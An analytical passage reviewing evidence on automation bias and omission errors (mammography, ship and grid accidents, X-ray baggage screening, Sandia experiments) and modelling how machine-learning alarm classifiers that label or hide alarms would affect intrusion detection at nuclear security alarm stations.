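That scepticism also led the second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, while they dismissed none that a human first reader had marked. The final decision caught 85.2% of cancers when the AI was the first reader, compared with 90.7% when a human was. The 13 dismissed cancers are enough to account for the gap, so the AI's failure to mark some cancers probably did not cause it.

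Second readers made more corrections when they knew who had given the first opinion, at a reported rate of 19.1% compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. It is unclear what these are percentages of, because according to the paper's table, second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, or 48%. The direction of the effect is plausible, but it too may apply mainly to false alarms.

### Accidents in which no alarm sounded

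Accident investigators start from a known failure and work backwards, so they don't have to search thousands of normal cases to find one. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report on a cruise ship that left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed and takes no account of drift. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship west. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

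Three alarms might have alerted the officers:

- The GPS unit chirped for one second, in a chart room behind the main console. The installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm.
- The autopilot had an alarm for position errors, which compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS unit was also using dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed data, the two positions always matched.
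- The crew normally set the depth alarm to 3 metres, but it was still at 0, the setting for harbours.

The officers had plenty of other information. The GPS screen showed in small letters that it had lost the satellites, and a separate radio navigation receiver gave the ship's true position. On the last evening, lookouts reported red lights that ships in the correct lane don't normally see, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did nothing. He also failed to see a buoy he expected to pass, but told the captain he had seen it. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

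The NTSB describes a "primary/backup inversion". The officers should have checked the status on the GPS screen and treated the position alarm as a backup. But earlier GPS faults had set off the alarm, so they seem to have assumed that the GPS was working whenever the alarm was silent. The captain required them to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so this check could not have exposed the error.

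The grounding involved more than an omission error. The officers also believed a detailed map display, which showed the ship on its planned track, over what the lookouts saw.

Missing alarms played a larger part in the blackout that hit North America on 14 August 2003. Alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which oversees the grid's reliability, the operators received no new alarms after 14:14 and took more than 90 minutes to suspect a fault. The Register (2004) reports that three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off without the operators knowing, and that the operators discounted phone calls warning them of trouble. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists among the causes the company's lack of procedures to keep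 operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. Such procedures would help when an alarm system stops, but not when it is running normally and misses a single event.

These reports show that trained professionals make omission errors when the stakes are high, and that the errors can last for hours despite repeated contrary evidence. They also include steps that a laboratory experiment would probably leave out, such as an alarm that nobody connected or a manual check that used the same faulty data. Investigators can confirm some of those steps without relying on anyone's memory. For example, the Royal Majesty's electronic log recorded the loss of the GPS signal to the minute.

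Accident reports can't establish how often people make errors of omission with an automated aid, or how often they would have made them without it. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew crashed in Detroit after taking off without extending the flaps and slats, which provide extra lift at low speed. The NTSB found in *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988) that the crew had skipped the checklist that covers these settings. According to an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1989), the system meant to warn them had no electrical power. The crew may have been relying on the warning or simply have forgotten, as crews could before such warnings existed.

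A later Flight Safety Foundation article lists four nearly identical accidents between 1987 and 2008, each with the flaps unset and the warning system not working. To calculate an omission rate, investigators would also need to know how many other crews began to taxi in the same condition but noticed in time and took off safely.

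## Experiments in security screening and nuclear safeguards tasks

Airport screening is more like guarding a site than medicine or aviation is, because someone may be hiding what the operator is looking for. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags and send suspicious bags to a colleague to search. At some airports, an automated detector draws a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. In a simulation, researchers know which bags contain a bomb, so they can count the bombs that both the detector and the screener missed.

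### Bombs that the detector missed

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 98 professional screeners on finding bombs built into laptops and other electrical goods. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb and 32 others contained a gun or a knife. Some screeners saw the electronics in separate trays without an automated detector, some saw them in trays with the detector, and the rest saw them packed inside bags with the detector.

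In an experiment by Huegli and colleagues, an automated detector framed 12 of 16 bombs (75%) and raised false alarms on 9% of the images without a bomb. Screeners missed 60% of the bombs in trays that the detector did not frame, and 82% of those in bags. The researchers conclude that screeners missed most of these bombs because they relied too much on the detector.

The results for trays only weakly support that conclusion. Screeners with the detector caught 58% of the framed bombs and 40% of the unframed ones, or about 54% of all 16. Screeners without it caught fewer, so they missed more than 46%. If the four unframed bombs were as hard to recognise as the others, the detector raised the miss rate for unframed bombs by at most about 14 percentage points, and it may not have raised it at all. The 82% has no baseline, because nobody searched packed bags without the detector.

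Screeners in the bag group seem to have missed more bombs than those in the tray group mostly because they were less ready to reject an image. When no frame appeared, the tray group rejected 9% of harmless images and the bag group rejected 3%. Together with the miss rates, these figures imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 for trays and 1.0 for bags, so packing the electronics made the bombs only slightly harder to tell from harmless objects. If the bag group had been as ready to reject an image as the tray group, it would have missed about 65% of the unframed bombs instead of 82%. This estimate is rough because each screener saw only four such bombs and some of the wrong rejections were for guns or knives that weren't there.

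Screeners did much better when they could see a bomb's wires, battery and detonator. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human-machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners using three simulated detectors. The weakest flagged 21% of explosives and raised false alarms on 5% of harmless bags. According to *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, screeners caught at least 79% of complete bombs with every detector. The weakest detector missed 79 of every 100 bombs, so screeners must have caught at least 58 of those 79, an omission rate of at most 27%.

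In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 99 screeners used a detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%, and caught between 90% and 93% of the bombs. By the same reasoning, they missed at most 28% to 40% of the bombs that the detector missed. The detector's hit rate was the same in the 2022 test, so it can't explain why screeners missed so many more then. The most likely reason is that the bombs were better concealed in 2022, although they were also rarer.

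In the 2022 experiment, more bombs got through because screeners dismissed correct alerts than because the detector gave no alert. Of the 16 bombs in trays, the average screener let through five that the detector had marked with a frame and 2.4 that it had not. In the 2020 experiment, screeners also ignored about half of the true alerts for bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator, when the detector had an 86% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate. A simple remedy for these failures of compliance is to send every flagged bag to be searched. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* found that this caught more explosives than letting screeners judge the alerts, with slightly more false alarms. But it doesn't catch the bombs that the detector misses, so screeners still have to check the unflagged bags.

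An alert in the wrong place can also make people miss something else. For some screeners in the 2025 experiment, all the wrong frames appeared on images with a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag. Their miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher than that of screeners whose wrong frames appeared only on harmless bags. Both groups took about the same time over the images, so the first group may have spent time on the frame that they would otherwise have spent on the rest of the bag. The detector wasn't malfunctioning when it failed to flag the knives, because it wasn't designed to find them.

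### Aids that mark a place, grade their advice or hide images

*The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) compared an aid that marks a possible knife with one that only advises the screener to stop or pass the bag. Sixty participants saw each image for 0.25 to 3 seconds. When the aids were 90% reliable, both improved sensitivity, and marking the location helped more. At 60% reliability, the benefit disappeared.

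Liechty suggests that a mark lets people check their decision within a small area. That would help them reject a false alarm, but not find a knife that the aid has missed, because the knife lies outside any marked area. Marking could therefore have led to a higher omission rate even though its overall score was better. Sensitivity doesn't show whether it did, because it combines hits and false alarms over all the bags.

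Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested three ways of presenting advice in a simulated subway checkpoint. The 18 graduate students had nine seconds per image, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item. Three groups of six students used aids with hit rates of 70%, 80% and 90% and false alarm rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, respectively. Every student tried a plain display ("Danger" or "Safe"), a graded display that added "Warning" and "Possible safe", and a mode that hid the images judged safe.

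Students with the best aid did worse with the graded display (a d′ of 1.87) than with the plain one (about 2.8), and worse than the aid alone (2.56), although the graded display should have helped them find the aid's misses. In 100 images, the best aid would miss three forbidden items. Two would be among the nine images labelled "Possible safe" and the third among the 57 labelled "Safe", so a student short of time could find most of the misses by searching the nine carefully. Zhou thinks that the extra messages confused the students. With six students in each group, one or two confused people could have produced this result, and Zhou doesn't report how many of the aid's misses the students found.

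Students couldn't make omission errors, in the sense used here, in the hiding mode because they couldn't inspect the hidden images. The least accurate aid would hide nine of every 30 forbidden items, and the best would hide three. Students with the least accurate aid found this unacceptable and wanted to check every "safe" image. Those with the best aid gave the hiding mode their highest trust ratings, although most of the differences in ratings could be due to chance.

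### Sandia's experiments with model errors

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States study how mistakes by machine-learning models affect nuclear safeguards work, the international monitoring meant to ensure that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Analysts may have to search large numbers of photographs for signs of nuclear activity. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) gave online workers a simpler search task that needs no expertise, finding a T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars.

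When 37 people searched images for Ts without help, they found about 74% of them. In the next experiment, a simulated model drew boxes around the Ts it detected. It was right on 50% to 95% of images, and its errors were divided equally between misses, false alarms and boxes around the wrong shape when a T was present. Whatever the model's accuracy, people found fewer than 70% of the Ts it failed to mark. The model's effect may be larger than this comparison shows, because Matzen and colleagues recruited more reliable workers for the aided experiment.

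False alarms were much easier to deal with because people only had to look at the shape in the box. People rejected nearly all false alarms when the model was often wrong, but fewer when it was right 95% of the time.

A third experiment, with 587 people, separated the two kinds of error more fully. Some groups used a model whose only errors were missed Ts, and others used a model whose only errors were false alarms. People again coped worse with misses than with false alarms. In groups where misses made up two thirds of the errors, people found fewer of the missed Ts when the model was 90% accurate than when it was 70% accurate.

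People without a model spent longer on images where they missed the T than on those where they found it, because finding it ends the search. With a model that missed Ts, the two times did not differ significantly. This is consistent with people missing Ts because they searched the unmarked images but gave up sooner.

Among people who used the 50% accurate model, those who overestimated its accuracy responded correctly to 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Matzen and colleagues attribute this difference to relying too much on the model, but people may instead have overestimated its accuracy because they missed its errors.

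In the fourth experiment, people found more of the Ts that the model had missed when they were told that it was most important to correctly classify the images *without* a T. The instruction probably drew their attention to the unmarked images, where those Ts were.

### Professionals and novices

In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues used a task closer to safeguards work, asking people to look for the curved cooling towers of power plants in photographs. The simulated model was right 80% of the time. Online novices did worse when the model was wrong than when they had no model. A small group of nuclear experts from Sandia did about as well when it was wrong as they did without it. The experts could probably recognise a cooling tower at a glance, so this result may be due more to the easy target than to their expertise. *The Cognitive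 Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* also found that the effects of a model's output differed between a safeguards task and a general search task.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 professional screeners with 30 students. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75% of the time. The aid raised the students' detection sensitivity (d′) from 1.15 to 1.49 but left the screeners' at about 2.3.

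When the aid reported no target, screeners agreed 96% of the time and students 88%. This is weak evidence that professionals are more inclined to rely on an aid, because most of the gap existed without one. The results for people without the aid imply that screeners, who are better at recognising a harmless bag, cleared about 94% of harmless images and students about 89%. The aid never reported "no target" when a target was present, so participants had no opportunity to make an omission error by agreeing with a wrong report.

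Student results are likely to overstate omission errors for threats that a professional recognises easily, such as a complete bomb with visible wires, but may not do so for well-concealed threats. Certified screeners missed most of the unframed bombs inside electronics, and their training gave them little advantage when the parts they had learned to recognise were hidden.

### How often targets appear

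| People and task | Images with a target | Aid's hit rate | Aid's false alarm rate | Unflagged targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, bombs in electronics, trays (2022) | 12.5% | 75% | 9% | 60% |
| Screeners, bombs in electronics, bags (2022) | 12.5% | 75% | 9% | 82% |
| Screeners, complete bombs (2025) | 24% | 75% | 7% | At most 28–40% |
| Students, subway baggage | 30% | 70–90% | 10–30% | Not reported |
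| Online workers, letter search (second experiment) | 60% | 44–94% | 4–42% | More than 30% |

Targets were far more common in all of these experiments than in real security work. At airports, about 2–4% of X-ray images show a prohibited item, and almost all of those are tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that airports insert pictures of threats into images of real bags, partly because screeners are more likely to miss threats when threats are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same effect in medicine, where readers missed cancers when 1% of cases had cancer but found those same cancers when half of the cases did.

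Speed, Wooy and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example in *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science*, a presentation about alarm stations. In a general search task, 58 people each judged 1,000 images without an aid, taking up to seven seconds per image. Depending on the group, 1, 10, 100 or 500 of the images contained a target, and the last image always did. Of the 14 people who had only that one target, one found it. People raised few false alarms in any group, so they were strongly inclined to answer "no target".

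Rarity may not be the whole explanation. Nobody in the group with 100 targets found the last one either, and people who had a target in every second image found only about half of them. Many participants may have been tired or bored by the thousandth image. The presentation is mainly about situation awareness, an operator's understanding of what is happening at a site and what is likely to happen next, but the experiment measured only detection.

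People are more willing to report a target when targets are frequent, so these experiments probably understate the omission rate in real work. It is less clear whether they understate how many omissions the aid causes. If 13 of 14 people would miss a very rare target anyway, an aid can add at most about seven percentage points to the omission rate. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett found little or no earlier research on how people use an automated aid when targets are rare. In their experiment, an aid improved sensitivity, which might offset some of the harm from targets being rare.

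### How close these tasks are to alarm assessment

An alarm station operator also looks for rare threats that someone may have concealed, and has little time to decide. In these experiments, however, the researchers chose which bombs the detector would miss, whereas a real attacker would try to find out what it misses and exploit that.

European rules also require screeners to take a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images. The screener experiments lasted 60 to 90 minutes, so they can't show what happens to an operator's checking late in a long shift.

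Every trial also presented one image and asked for an answer, so a participant could search the image badly but couldn't forget it was there. But an operator responsible for many sensors has to decide where to look, and may never open the camera view that shows an intruder.

Only Zhou's experiment included hidden images, and the students had no way to open them. An alarm classifier could instead list the alarms it hides so that the operator can check them. None of these experiments measured how often people would open such a list, or how carefully they would search it after weeks of finding only false alarms caused by animals and wind.

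## What the evidence predicts for alarm station operators

Speed (2019), in *Portable Intrusion Detection System Alarm Station Operator Interface Improvements*, analysed the alarm station operator's job by interviewing two people who had done it at Sandia. The job has three main steps:

1. A sensor on a fence or in a building raises an alarm, and the display shows the sensor's type and location.
2. The operator looks at camera images from around the time of the alarm and decides whether the cause is planned work, something harmless, a faulty sensor or a threat.
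3. If it may be a threat, the operator sends guards, tells them where to go and what hazards to expect, and keeps passing on information until a commander at the scene takes over.

The second step requires more than a quick look at a picture. The two experts also wanted to know about the weather, the readings of other sensors, how reliable the sensor had been and what activity was normal for the site. One expert gave 78 of 85 pieces of information one of the top two importance ratings, and the other rated 55 that highly. The operator may also face someone who is trying to hide, although real attacks are extremely rare.

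Federal regulation requires American nuclear power plants to "assess and initiate response to all alarms", so operators may not skip the ones that look harmless. Under the eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, plants must also record the cause of each alarm and how they dealt with it. At least two alarm stations must display the alarms, and each must always have a trained operator with no other duties that would interfere with the work.

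This duty may become less explicit. *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026, would remove from this regulation the requirements to assess every alarm and record its cause. Plants would still have to be able to detect and assess alarms, and the operators in both stations would still have to know how each alarm was finally resolved. Other record-keeping rules might still apply.

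Sites consider classifiers because of nuisance alarms. Federal guidance summarised in *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) recommends no more than one nuisance alarm and one alarm with no identifiable cause per day in each zone of up to 100 metres. A square site with sides of 400 metres has 16 such zones, so within these limits it could have 32 unwanted alarms a day, or one every 45 minutes. Bad weather can produce far more. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) reported about 5,000 radar and video alarms at a traditional perimeter on one rainy day, an average of one every 17 seconds. If each alarm took an operator 20 seconds, that day's alarms would take 28 hours.

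In an informal trial that Speed describes, the lead developer of an alarm display tried to acknowledge alarms that arrived about every five seconds. The developer was quickly overwhelmed, partly because each acknowledgement involved several menus. Speed also worried that operators who almost never see a real attack might start turning off alarms without checking them properly. Any classifier should therefore be compared with operators who already miss some real alarms among the harmless ones, rather than with one who checks everything perfectly.

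### Published alarm classifiers

Researchers at Sandia have published work on two kinds of classifier. One analyses video after a sensor raises an alarm, and the other combines data from several sensors before any alarm reaches the operator.

*Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, by Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues, describes a system that sends the video to a machine-learning model first. If the model is highly confident that the cause is harmless, the system logs the alarm but doesn't display it. If the model is less confident, the operator may receive a warning with the model's best guess and can review it. If the model is highly confident that there is an intruder, the system alerts the operator.

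The researchers tested only the models. An image-recognition network converted each video frame into a list of features. Two other networks, which retain information from earlier frames, used those features to decide whether the video showed a person or only background. The videos showed a fence line by day and night, in sun and rain, sometimes with animals. The better network was right about 93% of the time, and averaging the two didn't improve on that.

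This 93% combines missed people with harmless scenes that the model mistook for people, so it doesn't show how many intruders the system would miss. Galiardi and colleagues also cut the videos into short clips. A real intrusion would produce many clips, so the miss rate would depend on how the system combined them. An earlier Sandia model that judged single frames did better. The paper's results section discusses false negatives and false positives separately, but its final paragraph swaps the two terms.

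The other approach, deliberate motion analytics, uses machine learning and statistical tracking to separate alarms caused by an intruder's purposeful movement from those caused by foliage and weather, according to Russell's *Deliberate Motion Analytics Fused Radar and Video Test Results*. On the rainy day with about 5,000 radar and video alarms, the combined system raised no nuisance alarms.

*Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports more recent tests in which testers moved through an area outside a fence in four ways, 35 times each. The system detected all 140 attempts. For each way of moving, 35 detections out of 35 support a detection rate of at least 92% with 95% confidence, because a system with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of detecting all 35 attempts. Sandia ran another 576 tests at a simulated perimeter for a small reactor,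 and the results exceeded the US Department of Energy's requirements.

Combining sensors can also find intruders that a single sensor would miss. In 95 drone flights, adding a second type of sensor raised the detection rates of three radars by 10% to 83% relative to their original rates. It also removed between 31 and 505 nuisance alarms a day. A fair comparison therefore has to include the extra detections from this kind of classifier as well as any alarms it wrongly suppresses.

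These are good results, but they come from planned tests. The researchers also collected the nuisance alarms outside the fence over only 28 hours, which is too short to cover a year's weather and wildlife. Sandia planned to complete a vulnerability assessment in June 2026 and to have the system ready for commercial use by September 2028.

No study appears to have measured how often alarm station operators miss intrusions that a classifier has hidden or labelled as harmless. Predictions about these operators have to come from studies of other jobs and from simulations.

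### Labelling alarms and hiding them

If a classifier only labels alarms, the operator can still open the camera view for an alarm labeled a probable nuisance, so overlooking an intruder in that view is an omission error. The experiments with pilots, radiologists and baggage screeners are relevant because those people could also see what the aid had missed.

The absence of a mark can also act as a label. *Central alarm station interface for situation awareness* (Speed, 2021), a patent, describes a display that shows alarms, looks for patterns in where and when they occur, and identifies them as genuine if it finds one. An operator might come to treat an alarm outside any pattern as harmless, much as some radiologists treated an unmarked mammogram as a reason not to recall the patient.

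If a classifier hides an alarm, the operator often has nothing to notice. The miss is then the system's failure, and more vigilance, training or accountability on the operator's part can't prevent it. The site's other defences, such as a patrol or another sensor, may still find the intruder. An investigator would do better to ask who chose the classifier's settings, and what evidence they had that hiding alarms was safe, than to ask why the operator failed to respond.

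The system that Galiardi and colleagues describe hides the alarms that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence and labels the uncertain ones. This is a sensible division of work if the model is rarely both confident and wrong. The operator would have fewer alarms to check, and those that remained would be more worth checking. But if the model confidently classified a real event as harmless, the operator would never see the alarm.

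A log of hidden alarms would let operators catch such mistakes, but few would stay interested enough to keep searching it carefully. Suppose a site has 32 nuisance alarms a day and a real intruder sets off an alarm once a year, which is probably far more often than at most guarded sites. If the classifier hid 3% of real alarms, an operator who opened every hidden alarm would find an intruder about once in 33 years, after looking at nearly 400,000 harmless alarms.

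Speed proposed a compromise for busy periods. One operator would sort alarms with two buttons, "keep" and "defer". Kept alarms would go to a colleague who was building a picture of the whole site, and deferred alarms would wait in a queue until there was time to record their causes. Somebody would eventually examine every alarm, but an intruder who triggered a deferred alarm could have reached their target by then. The proposal was at an early stage, and nobody had yet compared it with the customer's requirements.

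It is also unclear whether hiding alarms would satisfy current American rules. A plant could argue that a sensor's signal isn't an alarm until the classifier passes it on, or that the classifier has assessed the alarms it hides. Horowitz concludes that a plant could use deliberate motion analytics for both detection and assessment, but might need exemptions or approved alternatives, along with performance testing.

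### When a classifier improves detection

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses "detection" for the sensor's response alone, while the Department of Energy includes the assessment that follows. In the Department of Energy's sense, the chance of detecting an intruder at a site with a classifier is:

detection = S × [c × a + (1 − c) × r]

- S is the chance that the sensors respond to the intruder.
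- c is the share of real intrusion alarms that the classifier passes on as possible threats.
- a is the share of those alarms that the operator recognises as intrusions.
- r is the share of the remaining real alarms that somebody recognises anyway, in time to act.

If a classifier only labels alarms and nobody else recovers the missed ones, the operator's omission rate is 1 − r. If the classifier hides alarms and the operator has no other way to see the intruder, r is close to 0 unless a patrol or another sensor helps.

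Suppose the sensors respond to 95% of intruders and an operator without a classifier recognises 90% of the resulting alarms. The site then detects 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of intruders. Now suppose a classifier passes on 97% of the real alarms, and the operator recognises 97% of those because there are fewer nuisance alarms to deal with. These figures are illustrative.

The site detects 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 89.4% of intruders if nobody recovers the other 3%, and 90.8% if the operator recovers half of them. The classifier helps in both cases.

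The classifier would improve detection overall but cause some misses, as decision aids often do. Out of 1,000 intruders, the sensors would respond to 950. The classifier would hide about 28 of those alarms, and the operator alone would have recognised about 26 of them if they were no harder than the rest. The operator would recognise about 65 more of the alarms that the classifier passed on than without it, for a net gain of 39.

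To find the point at which a classifier stops helping, set its result equal to the operator's success without it, which we can call a0. S appears on both sides and cancels out:

c × a + (1 − c) × r = a0

c = (a0 − r) ÷ (a − r)

In the example, a classifier that hides alarms has to pass on at least 93% of the real ones (0.90 ÷ 0.97). If the operator can recover half of the real alarms it hides, the minimum falls to 85% (0.40 ÷ 0.47).

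| Real alarms passed on (c) | Detection if nobody recovers the rest | Detection if the operator recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91.2% | 91.7% |
| 97% | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| 90% | 82.9% | 87.7% |
| 80% | 73.7% | 83.2% |
| No classifier | 85.5% | 85.5% |

The case for hiding alarms depends on the operator doing better with the ones that remain. If a, the share of displayed real alarms that the operator catches, stayed at 90%, a classifier that only removed alarms would have to pass on every real one just to break even. Nobody seems to have measured a. It could rise because the operator has more time, or because the classifier has removed real alarms that were hard to recognise anyway. Only the extra time would improve detection, since removing the hard cases doesn't help the operator catch them.

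It might also not rise much. Even after a classifier removes 99% of nuisance alarms, real intrusions would still be extremely rare among the rest, and people are bad at finding rare targets. Operators would also get less practice at judging unclear images. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper about reviews of nuclear safety documents, Stein (2026) warns that staff who stop doing the routine work themselves may lose the skills they need to notice an AI's mistakes. The same could happen in an alarm station, though this extrapolates from a slower kind of work.

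Labelling looks better than hiding in every row of the table, on the assumption that the operator does equally well on the passed alarms in both designs. With labels, the operator still has to spend some time on the probable nuisances. If that reduced their success on the passed alarms from 97% to 95%, the site would detect 89.0% of intruders with labelling and 89.4% with hiding. In this example, where the operator recovers half of the mislabelled intrusions, labelling loses its advantage if success on the passed alarms falls by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

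Labelling is more valuable when the classifier is worse than the site believes. If the classifier passed on only 90% of real alarms, the operator would detect 86.0% of intruders with labelling, even at the lower success rate of 95%, and 82.9% with hiding. A site should therefore have strong evidence about c before it hides any alarms.

Sandia's perimeter tests provide some of that evidence. They measured the sensors and the algorithm together, so their result corresponds to S × c. In the example, a classifier that hides alarms needs a combined figure of at least 88%, and the tests support at least 92% for each way of moving. That would be enough if the operator's success rose to 97%. But the testers weren't trying to defeat the system, and a real intruder would have reason to. Ordinary performance tests may therefore overstate c for people trying to avoid detection, which is the value that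 matters most.

The formula also simplifies a real intrusion by treating it as a single alarm. An intruder may set off several alarms, and a classifier that hides one may still show the operator the next. The extra alarms help only if the classifier's mistakes are fairly independent, and a classifier that misjudges someone at one sensor may well misjudge them at another.

### Predictions for labelled alarms

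The evidence supports four predictions about operators who can still open alarms a classifier has labelled probable nuisances. An operator "recovers" a mislabelled intrusion by recognising it despite the label.

| Factor | Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Operators recover a smaller share of mislabelled intrusions when the classifier mislabels fewer of them | Moderate to high | Operators recover at least as large a share with a classifier that mislabels 1 intrusion in 50 as with one that mislabels 1 in 5 |
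| Workload | Operators recover fewer mislabelled intrusions when many alarms arrive at once | High | Recovery is the same in busy and quiet periods |
| Accountability | Operators recover more if they answer for missed intrusions as well as for speed | Low to moderate | Operators who answer only for speed recover just as many |
| A second operator | Two operators who see the same labels miss more than two independent operators would | Moderate to high | If each alone misses half of the mislabelled intrusions, pairs miss a quarter or fewer |

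The prediction about reliability comes mainly from simulations such as Matzen and colleagues' search task, in which people found fewer of the unmarked targets when the model was more accurate. Operators would probably need weeks of experience with a classifier before its record affected them this much, so a one-hour experiment could wrongly suggest that the prediction had failed.

A more reliable classifier would usually still be the better choice, because it leaves fewer missed intrusions for the operator to catch. But the operator becomes a less effective backup, which matters if the classifier suddenly deteriorates after a software update or a camera change.

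When participants in the 1993 experiment had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all of the malfunctions that the automation missed, which is strong evidence that workload contributes to these errors. The rule against interfering duties gives American operators some protection, but a burst of alarms can overload even an operator with no other duties. Operators without labels would also miss more events in busy periods, so an experiment would need a group without labels to test whether labels do more harm at those times.

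Accountability is the least certain of the four, because it reduced omission errors among students but had no measurable effect when researchers imposed it on professional pilots. Like the pilots, alarm station operators already answer to an employer and often to a regulator. The effect could be larger at a site where managers have asked only about response times.

The prediction about a second operator draws on Skitka's crews, who missed about as many unflagged events as individuals did, and on the mammography readers, who often failed to correct a colleague's or an AI's miss. American rules could make the problem worse. They require the operators in both stations to know how each alarm was finally resolved, which helps them coordinate a response, but the second operator may then learn the first one's verdict before forming their own.

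If the classifier were good, even an independent second operator would add little by recovering mislabelled intrusions. In the example, raising r from 50% to 75% would increase detection by only 0.7 percentage points. A second independent judgement on the alarms that the classifier labels as threatening could add more, up to 2.7 points. For a site that pays for two operators, how they divide those alarms therefore matters at least as much as how they recover mislabelled intrusions.

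Sites could test all four predictions by inserting recorded intrusions into the operators' ordinary work, as airports do with pictures of weapons. A surprise test with a live intruder would be dangerous where the guards are armed. Some of the recordings would need nuisance labels that seemed to come from the classifier, and another group of operators would have to judge the same recordings without labels. To distinguish a recovery rate of 50% from one of 70% reliably, a study would need about 90 recordings in each condition, and more if a few operators judged many of them. But too many recordings would make intrusions seem common and artificially improve the operators' performance.

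If the classifier hid the alarms instead, none of these changes to the operator's work should affect recovery. An experiment that found a large effect would suggest that operators had another way to see the intruders, such as a camera they were already watching.

### Responses and their costs

Stations could make operators record why they cleared a zone. A useful reason would describe something in the image, such as "deer beside the outer fence", because an operator can't easily write that without looking. Choosing "animal" from a menu in which the classifier has already selected it would be very little evidence that the operator looked. Stein makes a similar point about safety reviews, where a record that only repeats the AI's reasoning can be mistaken for a real review.

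The display should also hide the classifier's label until the operator has entered a cause, so that the operator has to make an independent judgement first. The display should enforce this order because telling mammogram readers to look first was not enough. Operators would lose much of the time that labels save. At 20 seconds each, 32 alarms a day would take about 11 minutes, but 5,000 would take more than 24 hours. During busy periods, a site could require full reasons for a random sample of alarms, though operators shouldn't know in advance which ones.

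Having operators record their reasons would do more to make them look than to change what they conclude. An operator who sees a vague shape and decides it is probably an animal can honestly write "animal". Finding out how often such judgements are wrong would require recorded intrusions.

The reasons could also keep retraining from reinforcing the model's mistakes. Galiardi and colleagues suggest using operators' reviews to decide when a model needs retraining and to supply the data for it. If operators accept the labels without checking them, alarms that the model wrongly labelled harmless will be fed back to it as confirmed examples of harmless alarms, and retraining could make those mistakes more common. Only judgements that operators made before they saw the label should count as independent confirmation.

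Managers can also hold operators accountable for detection as well as speed by measuring the share of recorded intrusions they catch. This would cost little once the recordings existed, and operators would no longer gain by immediately accepting every "nuisance" label. A site should still check that this measure works before relying on it. The person who approved the classifier's settings, rather than the operators, should be accountable for alarms that the operators couldn't see.

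Independent audits are the most direct way to look for mistakes among suppressed alarms, which operators never see. The auditors would examine the original video without knowing the classifier's confidence. They could find patterns that the classifier had wrongly learned to treat as harmless, or seasonal changes in its performance. An audit happens too late to stop an intruder, but it can lead to a better classifier or a decision to stop hiding certain alarms.

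If auditors examined 3,000 randomly chosen suppressed alarms and found no intruders, the true share of suppressed alarms that were real intrusions could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At a site that suppresses 11,000 alarms a year, that could mean up to 11 suppressed intrusions a year. The audit also wouldn't reveal c, because calculating c requires knowing how many real intrusions there were. Auditors should therefore also run test intrusions through the classifier and count how many it suppresses.

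Some of the necessary arrangements already exist. Guidance summarised by Horowitz lets plants run one performance test a week in each perimeter segment instead of the usual operational test, and accepts 50 detections in 52 weeks. Draft guidance would require both the plant and an independent body, such as a national laboratory, to test a new kind of detection system before the regulator considers it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule would require people who don't manage or directly carry out the site's physical protection to review how well it works. Plants could add suppressed alarms to those reviews.

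The best use of a limited budget depends on whether operators can still open the alarms the classifier has labelled. If they can, requiring some independent judgements and measuring recovery with recorded intrusions would address the omission errors directly. If the classifier hides alarms, improving the operator's vigilance would not help catch the hidden ones, so the site should spend the money on testing c under varied conditions. Until it has done so, it could run the classifier in the background, with every alarm still on the operator's screen, and compare its decisions with the operators'.
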